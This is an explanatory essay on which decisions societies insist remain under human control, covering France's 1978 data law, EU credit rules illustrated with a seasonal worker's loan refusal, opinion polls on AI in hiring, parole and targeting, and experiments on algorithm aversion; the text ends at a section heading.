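# Which decisions societies insist stay under human control, and why

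## What does it mean for a decision to stay under human control?

Banks, welfare offices, employers, hospitals, courts and armies use software to sort information about people and suggest what to do about them. Sometimes the software also makes the decision, such as turning down a loan or issuing a fine, without anyone reviewing the case first. Societies accept this for some decisions and refuse it for others. These refusals appear in opinion polls, data protection and credit law, professional rules and arms talks, and what they give the person affected varies a good deal.

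An automated decision is one about a person or event that takes effect without a human making or approving it. A decision support system provides information or recommendations to a human, who makes the decision. These are the ends of a range, and much of the argument is about where one becomes the other.

### Weizenbaum and the French law of 1978

The idea that some decisions belong to people, whatever machines can do, is older than most of the systems it now applies to. In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning its users' sentences back into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but argued that they "ought not be given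 such tasks" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on his work). He thought some of their answers might even be correct, but would always rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

In another line from the same book, quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, Weizenbaum gives a different reason. Nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, so nobody ought yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer apply if machines ever became wise enough, whereas the argument from unacceptable grounds applies however well they perform. Someone who wants a human judge today may hold either view, and the two call for quite different rules.

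French legislators wrote a limit of this kind into law within two years of the book. Kayser-Bril's *France*, a country chapter for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, traces the law to an outcry over a government agency's plan to link several databases through social security numbers. Under Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision that involves judging someone's conduct may not rely at all on automated processing that produces a profile of the person's character. Administrative and private decisions may not rely on such processing alone, so a bank or a government office may use the profile if it also considers something else. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results invoked against you.

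Article 2 covers only judgments of conduct that draw on a profile, though Kayser-Bril's chapter describes the law as an unconditional ban on automated decision-making. The chapter counts some 4,500 speed cameras among France's automated processes, and they record over 17 million offences a year. As worded, Article 2 probably never applied to these cameras, because they measure speed and don't profile anyone.

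*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the European Union's limits on automated decisions to France's 1978 law and finds fewer than a handful of national equivalents before the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. When the European Commission drafted that directive in 1990, it copied the French formula for administrative and private decisions almost word for word but left out the stricter rule for courts. France kept both rules, and in 2018 a committee of the National Assembly adopted *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which restated the distinction between court decisions and all others.

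### Stages and loops

"A human decides" is imprecise because a decision has several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the work that automation can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. For a loan application, these are gathering facts (payslips, bank statements), recommending (a score and a suggested answer), deciding, and carrying out the decision (sending the letter, transferring the money). A bank can automate any of these without automating the others.

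Hardly anyone objects to software that collects payslips or sends money, so people argue mostly about the two middle stages. But the early stages matter more than this suggests, because a loan officer can weigh only what the first stage has gathered. If the system fetches three months of bank statements, the officer's decision rests on those three months.

Engineers describe a human's role by its position relative to the "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until the human approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while the human watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone having to watch, and people learn of the result afterwards, if at all.

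These positions match the upper steps of a scale devised by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, as revised on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers. On the fifth step, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. On the sixth, it acts unless the human disapproves. On the seventh, it acts and then informs the human, and on the eighth, it does everything autonomously. On the first four steps, the computer at most suggests options, so it only supports the human's decision.

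Writers do not all use "human in the loop" in the same way. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, reserve the term for arrangements where the AI leads and asks a person for suggestions or confirmation. They use "machine in the loop" for arrangements where the person leads and the AI helps. This distinction makes clear that a human in the loop may do little of the deciding.

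### One loan application under six rules

Rule-makers can require six kinds of human involvement. The table lists them from strictest to loosest, by how much the machine may do before a person must get involved.

| Requirement | What the machine may do | When a human comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use | Nothing, for this task | From the start |
| A human must decide | Gather facts and recommend | Before there is a decision |
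| A human must approve | Select the decision | Before it takes effect |
| A human must be able to override | Decide and carry out | While the system runs, if someone sees cause |
| A human must review on request | Decide and carry out | Afterwards, if the person affected asks |
| A named human must answer for the result | Decide and carry out | Afterwards, if someone demands an account |

Suppose a ski instructor in the French Alps applies to a bank in November for €8,000 to replace her car. The bank's scoring tool reads her last three months of bank statements, finds almost no income and puts her below the cut-off, although she earns enough over a full year to repay. Three months is the normal window in CNIL's *Recommandation concernant l’évaluation de la solvabilité* (2026), non-binding guidance on credit checks from the data protection authority that the 1978 law created. The guidance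 recommends that lenders be able to widen the window to as much as twelve months when an applicant with seasonal or irregular income asks them to. Her loan therefore depends on whether anyone, at any point, gets the chance to look at the other nine months of her income.

If the law bans automated scoring, a loan officer reads the applicant's file and she can explain the ski season in person, though she waits longer for an answer. The ban guarantees a human decision but not a good one, so the officer may still refuse her out of caution or dislike. Rule-makers can also ban a source of data while still allowing automated assessment. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the EU's law on consumer credit, allows lenders to assess applicants with automated tools but prohibits them from using social networks as a source.

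**A human must decide.** The tool may score the applicant, but the officer must judge the whole case, with the score as one part of it. The applicant gets her answer from somebody who has read the file and could have asked for the missing months. Whether this happens in a given bank depends on the officers' working conditions. CNIL suggests that lenders document whether officers can depart from the score without fear of the consequences, see at least the data that the tool used, have time to examine the file, and know how to do the analysis without the tool. It also suggests counting how often final decisions follow the tool and how often they depart from it. If officers never depart from it, the bank would have trouble showing that they make the decisions.

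**A human must approve.** Now the tool produces the refusal and the officer confirms it. The letter she receives may look the same, but the officer's job has changed from finding an answer to checking one, and it is easy to sign a refusal that already exists. In a 1992 comment that Bygrave quotes, the European Commission worried that a machine's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is now called automation bias. Bygrave concluded that if nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes the decision, the decision legally rests solely on automation, even if a person signed it.

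The Commission had in mind a variation for credit in which a score alone could grant a loan, but after a negative score the lender might withhold its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This limits human involvement to adverse decisions, those that refuse, remove or punish. A salaried applicant would get the money in seconds, while the ski instructor would wait for a person to study her case, which is better for someone in her position.

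**A human must be able to override.** The refusal goes out immediately, but a risk manager at the bank monitors the tool's results and can reverse one or switch the tool off. This power is part of the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for systems it classes as high-risk, which means people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop them. The manager would notice if refusals doubled overnight, but not if the tool refused one ski instructor because it worked as designed and misread an unusual working year.

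**A human must review on request.** Human review means that a person reconsiders an automated decision after it is made, and French rules on consumer credit come close to requiring this. In CNIL's view, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, lets a lender refuse credit using software alone if EU or French law authorises it with suitable safeguards, as the French consumer code does from 20 November 2026. All member states must apply the credit directive from that date, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a legal news site, reported. Without such authorisation, the lender has to show that automation is necessary for concluding the contract. It should then record why it cannot reasonably involve a person in every case, for instance because applicants expect a fast answer or because the cost would be insurmountable.

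The refusal stands unless the instructor contests it. The bank should have told her when she applied that she could ask for a re-examination, in which she can explain her finances to a person, in a remote interview if necessary. The European Parliament and Council also gave her the right to a clear explanation and to a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply to any credit assessment that *involves* automated processing, so the bank cannot avoid them by having an officer sign the refusal. She can also find out her score, with enough context to understand it. CNIL says a complex mathematical formula would not be an adequate explanation, and suggests a calculator that shows applicants how changing their figures affects the outcome.

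Review still has limits. A refusal stands if the applicant never asks for a review. Bygrave observed that, under the 1995 directive, a successful objection obliged the decision-maker only to look critically at the criteria, not to change them. Article 18 also limits the reviewer's discretion, meaning the freedom a rule leaves to choose among several lawful outcomes, because it lets a lender grant credit only where the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. The person who reviews the instructor's file can take the winter months into account but can't lend to her out of sympathy.

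**A named human must answer for the result.** A rule of this kind might require the bank to name an executive who answers for its scoring tool. This doesn't help her on the day of the refusal, since nobody has to open her file. It matters if it later emerges that the tool rejected seasonal workers for years, because a supervisor or a court can then question the executive and, if necessary, punish them. Weizenbaum described the alternative in 1972, in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* also quotes. He wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so nobody has a basis for challenging it. A harm for which no person can fairly be held to account, because a machine made the choice, is now called a responsibility gap. Article 18 of the credit directive places its duties on "the creditor", which is normally a firm, and doesn't name a responsible person.

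The six forms are not ranked by how well applicants fare. The instructor would do better with a reviewer who has an hour and twelve months of statements than with an officer who approves refusals by the hundred. Rule-makers also combine the forms. A French borrower already has both a ban on the use of social network data and a right to review, and a named executive could be responsible for decisions under any of the other five.

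### Opinion, statute, licence, treaty

A society can insist on human control in several ways, which differ in whom they bind. Public opinion binds nobody directly, but it influences what firms dare to automate and which issues legislators take up. A statute binds everyone in its territory, and courts enforce it. Under licensing, a regulator or professional body reserves an act for licence holders and can revoke the licence of a professional who hands the act to a machine. Treaties bind only the states that join them.

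The law can differ from what people say they want. Lubars and Tan asked people in the United States how much of each of 100 tasks, including cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner, they would hand over to AI, from none of it to all of it. On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any task, and they most often chose to lead while the AI assisted. The survey dates from 2019 and is weak evidence on any single task, since each task got about five answers, with little agreement among them. But the overall preference for human control is clear enough, and a French credit code that lets software alone refuse a loan does not follow it, even allowing for the difference in country.

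Regulators also change their positions. Around 2018, Kayser-Bril reported that CNIL was preventing the full automation of credit scoring. In 2026, CNIL set out the conditions under which a lender may fully automate a refusal. Practice can also lag behind a law that is still in force. From September 2017, French public bodies had to tell people when they had used an algorithm to reach a decision. A year later, journalists looked for cases in which an authority had done so and found none. Legislators had also exempted Parcoursup, the platform that matches school-leavers with university places.

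## Which decisions do people say a human should make?

Lubars and Tan's survey was too small to show how people feel about any single task. Pollsters have since asked thousands of people at a time about particular decisions. Researchers at Rutgers University lead one of the largest such projects, the National AI Opinion Monitor. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, they surveyed 5,154 US adults about AI, including its use in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure.

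Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final call on decisions such as hiring and parole without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted AI to have no part in it. Another 34% would let AI assist with hiring, and 26% with parole, as long as it didn't make the final call.

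For both hiring and parole, more people wanted to keep AI out than wanted it to advise a human, but in 2019 Lubars and Tan's respondents most often chose to lead while the AI assisted. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Someone who gets help cleaning the house can put up with a bad result or clean it again, but a job applicant or a prisoner has to live with somebody else's decision.

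### What Americans would let AI help with

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, asked 5,023 US adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. Most respondents would give AI some part in weather forecasts (74%), in detecting financial crime and benefit fraud (70% each), in drug development (66%) and in working out who might have committed a crime (61%). Most wanted it to play no role in governing the country, matchmaking or religious advice. The share who wanted AI to play a big role was not much more than a third in any area.

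Views on some tasks differed widely by education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85% saw a role for AI in developing medicines, against 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. A majority at every level of education wanted AI to have no role in matchmaking.

The stakes alone don't explain which tasks people would share with AI. Wrongly naming someone as a suspect can do far more harm than choosing a poor juror, yet 47% wanted no AI in selecting jurors and only 22% wanted none in identifying suspects. This may be because respondents assumed that software that names a suspect or flags a claim only gathers and analyses information for a detective or an official to act on, whereas selecting a juror is itself the decision. But the pollsters asked only about AI's role in each area, so respondents had to imagine who would act on its work.

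YouGov (2026) instead asked 1,099 US adults how AI now compares with people who do a job professionally. Only 10% thought AI was better at judging court cases, and 57% thought it was worse. The figures were 12% and 50% for choosing job candidates, 14% and 54% for driving, and 22% and 38% for diagnosing medical conditions. For judging court cases, 52% expected AI to still be worse a decade from now.

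These opinions are about ability. Someone could think a machine would judge better and still want a human judge, but few people seem to hold both views. Respondents who think AI is worse than a human judge don't have to choose between Weizenbaum's two reasons, that machines lack wisdom and that they decide on unacceptable grounds, because both are reasons to want a human judge.

### Britain and the European Union

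*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Of these, 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. The share was higher among people on low incomes (68%) and people with few digital skills (69%).

But people can be uncomfortable with AI decisions without insisting that a human make them. When the researchers asked people to weigh explanation against accuracy, 37% said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Roughly another 25% wanted an explanation with every decision but didn't insist that a human make it. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. In a separate question, 65% said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable. An explanation and a right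 to human review might therefore satisfy many uneasy people. The ski instructor in the French Alps now gets roughly that from her bank.

Concern also varied with the use. Three-quarters were concerned about driverless cars, 63% about mental health chatbots and 59% about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, but only 39% about facial recognition in policing. Ninety-one percent saw benefits in facial recognition, and 86% in AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan. For loans, 59% worried about whether the software would account for individual differences.

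Americans seem more open to AI in welfare, with 70% saying they would give it a role in searching for benefit fraud. The difference may come more from the task than from the country, because Pew asked about finding suspicious claims, while the British question was about who qualifies, and a mistake there can leave an honest claimant without money. Within Britain, 71% of Black respondents were concerned about AI in welfare, 12 points above the national figure.

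The EU's Eurobarometer survey asked people about AI at work in April and May 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (Eurobarometer, 2025) reports that 62% of respondents viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, but 74% supported banning fully automated decisions there. Fewer people accepted AI for judging workers than for protecting them. Euronews (2025) reported that 67% accepted it for ensuring workers' safety, 36% for assessing their performance, 31% for monitoring them and 16% for firing them automatically.

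Acceptance of automatic firing was unusually high in Poland (33%), Romania (28%) and Cyprus (25%). A country's general attitude to AI is a poor predictor of how many people there accept automatic firing. Cypriots were among the Europeans most likely to view AI at work negatively (41%), but more of them than average would let it fire people.

Views on which decisions a human should make may differ across countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes surveys in which Southeast Asians are far more optimistic about AI than North Americans or Europeans. In Singapore, 81% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States. Singaporeans may well accept more automated decisions than Americans do, but their trust in government regulation doesn't establish that.

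### Choosing military targets

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone in March 2026 about AI in war and civilian life. It found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. Respondents were almost evenly split on using AI for security surveillance, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

The youngest adults, born from 1997 to 2008, were the most opposed to AI target selection, rejecting it by 69% to 24%. The oldest, born from 1928 to 1945, supported it by 47% to 32%. In the British survey, however, people aged 55 and over leaned most towards human decision-makers.

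An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. Quinnipiac asked about selecting targets but didn't specify whether an officer would approve each one before a strike. Supporters may have pictured a system that suggests targets to a commander, and opponents a machine that fires by itself. If people make the same distinction in war as in hiring and parole, opposition to a weapon that needs no approval would probably be higher than 51%.

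### The decisions in order

The table ranks decisions by how many people refuse to leave them to AI. For firing and for the five decisions in the Rutgers survey, the figure counts everyone who didn't accept automation, including people with no opinion.

| Decision | Share who refuse | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a medical scan, if AI were proven more accurate | 95% | Quinnipiac University, US |
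| Hiring, loans, college admission, parole, priority for a medical procedure | Over 90% | Rutgers, US |
| Firing | 84% | Euronews, EU |
| Assigning the respondent's own tasks and schedule at work | 80% | Quinnipiac University, US |
| Workplace decisions in general (support for a ban) | 74% | Eurobarometer, EU |
| Selecting military targets (human approval not mentioned) | 51% | Quinnipiac University, US |

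Refusal is so common that this ranking barely distinguishes one civilian decision from another, and differences in wording could easily reorder the top rows. For scans, Quinnipiac offered "a combination of both AI and a human" and 81% chose it, but the question about bombing targets had no such option. The results therefore don't show that Americans care more about who reads a scan than about who chooses a bombing target.

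The share of Americans who want no AI at all, even as an assistant, varies much more.

| Decision or task | Want no AI | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Advising people about their faith in God | 73% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 66% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 60% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Hiring, loans, college admission, parole, priority for a medical procedure | 45–54% | Rutgers |
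| Selecting jurors | 47% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Providing mental health support | 36% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 22% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Developing new medicines | 18% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Searching for financial crimes or benefit fraud | 13–15% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Forecasting the weather | 12% | Kennedy and colleagues |

Rutgers' announcement gives a single range for its five decisions, so they share a row. A smaller share of people would accept an AI assistant for parole than for hiring, which suggests that people care more about keeping parole decisions under human control.

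This order does not show where people most need legal protection. Religious advice and matchmaking come first, but anyone who dislikes using a machine for either can choose not to. Applicants have no such choice about the software a bank or an employer uses, so their preferences have little effect without a rule to enforce them.

### How firm the refusals are

Small changes in a survey question can reverse its apparent result. *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a European Commission press release on the Eurobarometer survey, states that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. This claim is probably based on a question in which 53% agreed that robots and AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace, which is a belief about what the technology can do. Many of the same people must also have supported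 the ban on fully automated decisions, since 74% did. Someone can consistently think that a machine can be accurate and that a person should still decide.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In one British questionnaire, 63% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI decisions, while 37% wanted humans always to decide. Campaigners for and against human control could each accurately quote the figure that suits them. None of the polls offered the full range of arrangements from a ban to review on request, so they can't show how many people would accept each.

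**Unfamiliar cases.** Many respondents were judging systems they had never heard of. In the British sample, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan and 18% of AI that assesses welfare claims, though both are already in use. When Rutgers researchers asked Americans whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, they scored 48% on average, about what random guessing would give.

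People with little information may change their minds easily. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart. They asked about AI's effects and regulation, not about who should make decisions. When people were asked how AI would affect the country, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean the first answer perfectly predicted the second. Individuals' answers therefore changed a fair amount, although the share expecting a negative effect barely changed, from 42% to 39%.

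National totals on human control may change less than the individual answers behind them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that how people weigh explanation against accuracy changed little over two years, even as concern about AI in welfare rose from 44% to 59%. The two samples differed somewhat, so the rise is only indicative.

In two of the surveys, pollsters compared AI's performance with people's before asking respondents for their preference. The British researchers told respondents that many AI systems are meant to be faster and more accurate than a human can be, but that it may not always be possible to explain the systems' decisions. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 3% would rely on AI alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone. Neither survey gave a figure for how often doctors or officials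 make mistakes.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the answers on scans as a sign of distrust in AI. But respondents could reasonably expect a doctor and a machine together to catch more than the machine alone, in which case they gave up no accuracy by asking for both. To find out whether people want a human even if that makes the result less accurate, a pollster would have to tell them that adding the doctor does so. Only the 14% clearly chose the less accurate option, and experiments are better than polls for finding out why.

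The Rutgers sample came from an online market research company, which filled quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region instead of drawing people at random. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population. Such a sample could include too many people who are at ease with technology, but its level of AI use was close to that implied by the Quinnipiac poll, which dialled random telephone numbers. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 27% volunteered that they had never used one.

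Random recruitment is also imperfect, because most people decline. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts everyone lost since the first invitation to join its panel, was 3%. These sampling problems are unlikely to hide a majority where surveys found "fewer than one in ten", but gaps of a few points between surveys mean little. International comparisons are even less reliable. For example, one of the workplace surveys that Stanford HAI cites overrepresented urban and highly educated people in Nigeria.

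Many Americans already take advice from AI on serious matters. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 20% of all adults use chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,501 adults, found that more than a quarter had used AI for medical information in the past week. About as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it.

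This seems to conflict with the finding that roughly half of Americans want no AI in deciding who gets a medical procedure first. Most of the conflict disappears when we consider who makes the final decision. A woman who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer and see a doctor, but a patient can't ignore software that has moved them down a waiting list. People who act on answers without checking them are a harder case, because they are free to decide but in practice leave the decision to the machine. Critics fear the same of loan officers who approve loans based on the score alone.

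At work, people's choices explain less of the gap between opinion and practice. Four in five Americans told Quinnipiac they would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, setting their tasks and schedule. A European Commission (2025) survey of more than 70,000 EU workers found that 24% already have their schedules set automatically. These are different populations, and a scheduling program does much less than an AI supervisor would. But an employee who objects to automatic scheduling can often do little except complain or leave, so its spread is weak evidence that workers have come to accept it.

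## What makes people want a human to decide?

Polls that ask whether people want a human judge rarely show whether a better machine would change their minds. It would for some people, who object to the machine's performance because they think it makes more mistakes than a person or overlooks things that matter. Others object on principle and would still object if the machine outperformed every human. Weizenbaum gave one reason of each kind when he wrote that computers lack wisdom and that they decide on unacceptable grounds.

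Experimenters can separate the two by changing one feature of a decision and keeping the rest the same. For example, they could show two groups of people the ski instructor's loan refusal, telling one group that an officer made the decision and the other that software did. If they assign people to the groups at random, a clear difference in how the groups judge the refusal must come from what they believe about the decision-maker. They can then repeat the test with software that makes fewer mistakes than the officer. If the difference disappears, people were objecting to the software's performance.

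### Life-and-death decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, used this method in nine studies. They usually recruited about 240 Americans and Canadians per study through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about a decision by either a human or a machine and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it.

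| Decision | Outcome in the story | Rating of machine | Rating of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving choices that may cost lives | Not given | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | Not given | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Missile strike on a suspected terrorist | Four other children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |

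Participants rated the machine lower even when it made the same decision as the human with the same result. This doesn't yet show that they object in principle to a machine deciding, because one success is poor evidence of reliability. A participant could believe the machine got lucky with the child and would kill the next one.

Bigman and Gray's explanation was that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both think and feel. Participants in the parole study rated the machine 2.73 out of 5 for abilities such as planning and foresight, and 1.20 for capacities such as compassion and guilt. They rated the human parole board 3.88 and 3.70. Statistically adjusting for these ratings removed about 60% of the gap in acceptability. But that is only a correlation, and people who dislike the idea of a machine deciding may rate its mind lower for that reason.

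Bigman and Gray tested more directly whether people accept a machine more when it seems to have more of a mind. Some participants heard a machine speak expressively and describe itself as having emotions, while others heard a flat voice that denied having any. Participants rated the expressive machine higher for feeling (1.95 against 1.14) but did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspected that a machine with feelings unnerved people, which cancelled out the benefit. The difference in perceived feeling may also have been too small to matter, since 1.95 is still near the bottom of the scale. It is therefore plausible but unproven that people object to machines making decisions because machines seem to lack minds.

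Better performance had a much larger effect, at least when people could compare the machine with a doctor. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people which of the two should decide about the child's surgery. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the machine. The other 28% preferred the doctor, whose decisions would turn out badly five times as often. Their choice is the clearest case of a principled objection in these studies.

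In another version, each participant rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The machine with a 95% success rate was no more acceptable than the one with 75%, and the doctor's rating didn't rise with his success rate either. These results don't prove that people are indifferent to performance. Participants may have taken the question to be about who has the right to decide for an injured child whose parents nobody can reach, and being good at such decisions doesn't give anyone that right. Someone could consistently deny that a machine has this right and still choose it if more children would recover.

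### Intuition and special cases

Two other explanations concern what people think machines can do. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, argued that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, meaning open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition. They ran four laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. In one field study, described in Boston University's summary (2020), they placed Facebook advertisements for dating advice and financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked more often on the dating advertisement when the advice came from a human, but the source made no difference for financial advice.

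In the other field study, every advertisement offered dating advice from an algorithm, but one version added that studies show that objective, quantifiable data is the best basis for choosing whom to date. That version got more clicks. One sentence in an advertisement is unlikely to overturn a moral conviction, so people's reluctance was probably about how well the algorithm would perform. Castelo and colleagues likewise write in their own short account, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), that consumers often expect algorithms to be less effective where humans rely on intuition or emotions.

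Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use a medical service, and would pay less for it, if a machine provided it. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will not account for what is unusual about you. People who thought of themselves as more unusual were more resistant. The resistance disappeared when the machine's care was described as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the machine only supported a human provider's decision.

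Uniqueness neglect is an objection to how well a system performs, but a high average success rate doesn't fully answer it. A patient who hears that a system is right nine times out of ten may suspect she is the tenth case. Such suspicions are sometimes correct. A bank's scoring tool could have an excellent record with salaried applicants and still misjudge a ski instructor.

Researchers then disagreed about how strong this resistance is. In three of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants chose between two providers for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker implant, using a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that the average answers favoured the machine when it had a better record than the human. They ranged from 4.64 to 5.25 when its record was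 slightly better, and from 5.48 to 5.97 when it was much better. Participants favoured a better human even more strongly than a better machine.

In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and colleagues (2020) replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that patients weigh having a human provider against accuracy and price, and that a large enough advantage in either can outweigh it. In an experiment where all three varied, the type of provider mattered most, closely followed by accuracy, with price far behind. But that order depends on the options offered. Accuracy varied only between 81% and 87%, and a wider range would probably have put it first. Pezzo and Beckstead warned in a second reply that other researchers could cite such studies as if accuracy could never overcome resistance. Both sides agree that most of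 this resistance can be overcome if the alternative offers enough in return.

### People who prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people can also trust a machine more than other people. In the study, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after receiving advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses.

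Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and changed to 153 would have moved 50% of the way toward the advice. On average, participants moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar for predicting the chart positions of songs (37% versus 21%) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (38% versus 26%). When 119 researchers in the field predicted the dating result, they expected on average that people would give more weight to human advice.

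The dating result seems to contradict Castelo and colleagues, whose Facebook users preferred a human for dating advice. But Logg's participants were predicting a stranger's feelings, while the Facebook users were looking at advice for themselves. Longoni and colleagues similarly found that resistance disappeared when the patient was somebody else. Logg's human advisers were also anonymous members of the public, and an algorithm can seem better than 48 strangers but worse than a professional matchmaker or a doctor.

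People also liked the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgment. In another experiment, national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Some resistance to machines therefore comes from people's confidence in their own judgment, and better or more humanlike software would not necessarily remove it.

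In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants received advice but gave the final answer themselves. In one, 403 people chose whether an algorithm's estimate or a human's would determine their bonus, so those who picked the algorithm did give up the final answer. But the bonus was at most a dollar, whereas lives or freedom were at stake in Bigman and Gray's stories, so the two sets of results are compatible. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three options for the child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the machine alone.

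### Which occupations people would automate

The early experiments each tested only a handful of decisions. For their 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, from clergy to file clerks. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

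*Morally Repugnant AI?*, a set of seminar slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), describes a survey in which each respondent read standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations. Respondents first said whether AI, given its current capabilities, should assist workers with each job's core tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining that AI could outperform humans at these tasks at a much lower cost.

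A majority of respondents supported full automation for 30% of occupations with current AI and for 58% with the better and cheaper AI. Support for AI as an assistant rose only from 94% to about 96%, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on the website of SUFE, a university in Shanghai.

Friis and Riley measured principled objections separately, using seven statements about each occupation. One was that the job should remain off-limits to machines "no matter how advanced AI becomes", and another was that the respondent would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing it. They averaged the answers into a "moral repugnance" score from 1 to 7. They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if its score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than the margin of error, and about 12% of occupations were.

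*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post, lists some of the scores. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges and hearing officers (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest at 2.17, and transportation planners scored 2.38.

People probably want humans in these occupations for different reasons. A machine that runs faster than any sprinter doesn't do the sprinter's job better, because the audience came to see what a human body can do. Priests and therapists may be similar, if part of what they offer is another person's attention. This doesn't explain the score for administrative law judges, who settle disputes with government agencies. Their work is making decisions about people, and claimants don't usually go to a hearing for human contact. Respondents must have had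 another reason for rejecting a machine there. They may believe that only a person has the authority to rule on someone's case, but the survey doesn't identify the reason.

### How much of the resistance is about performance?

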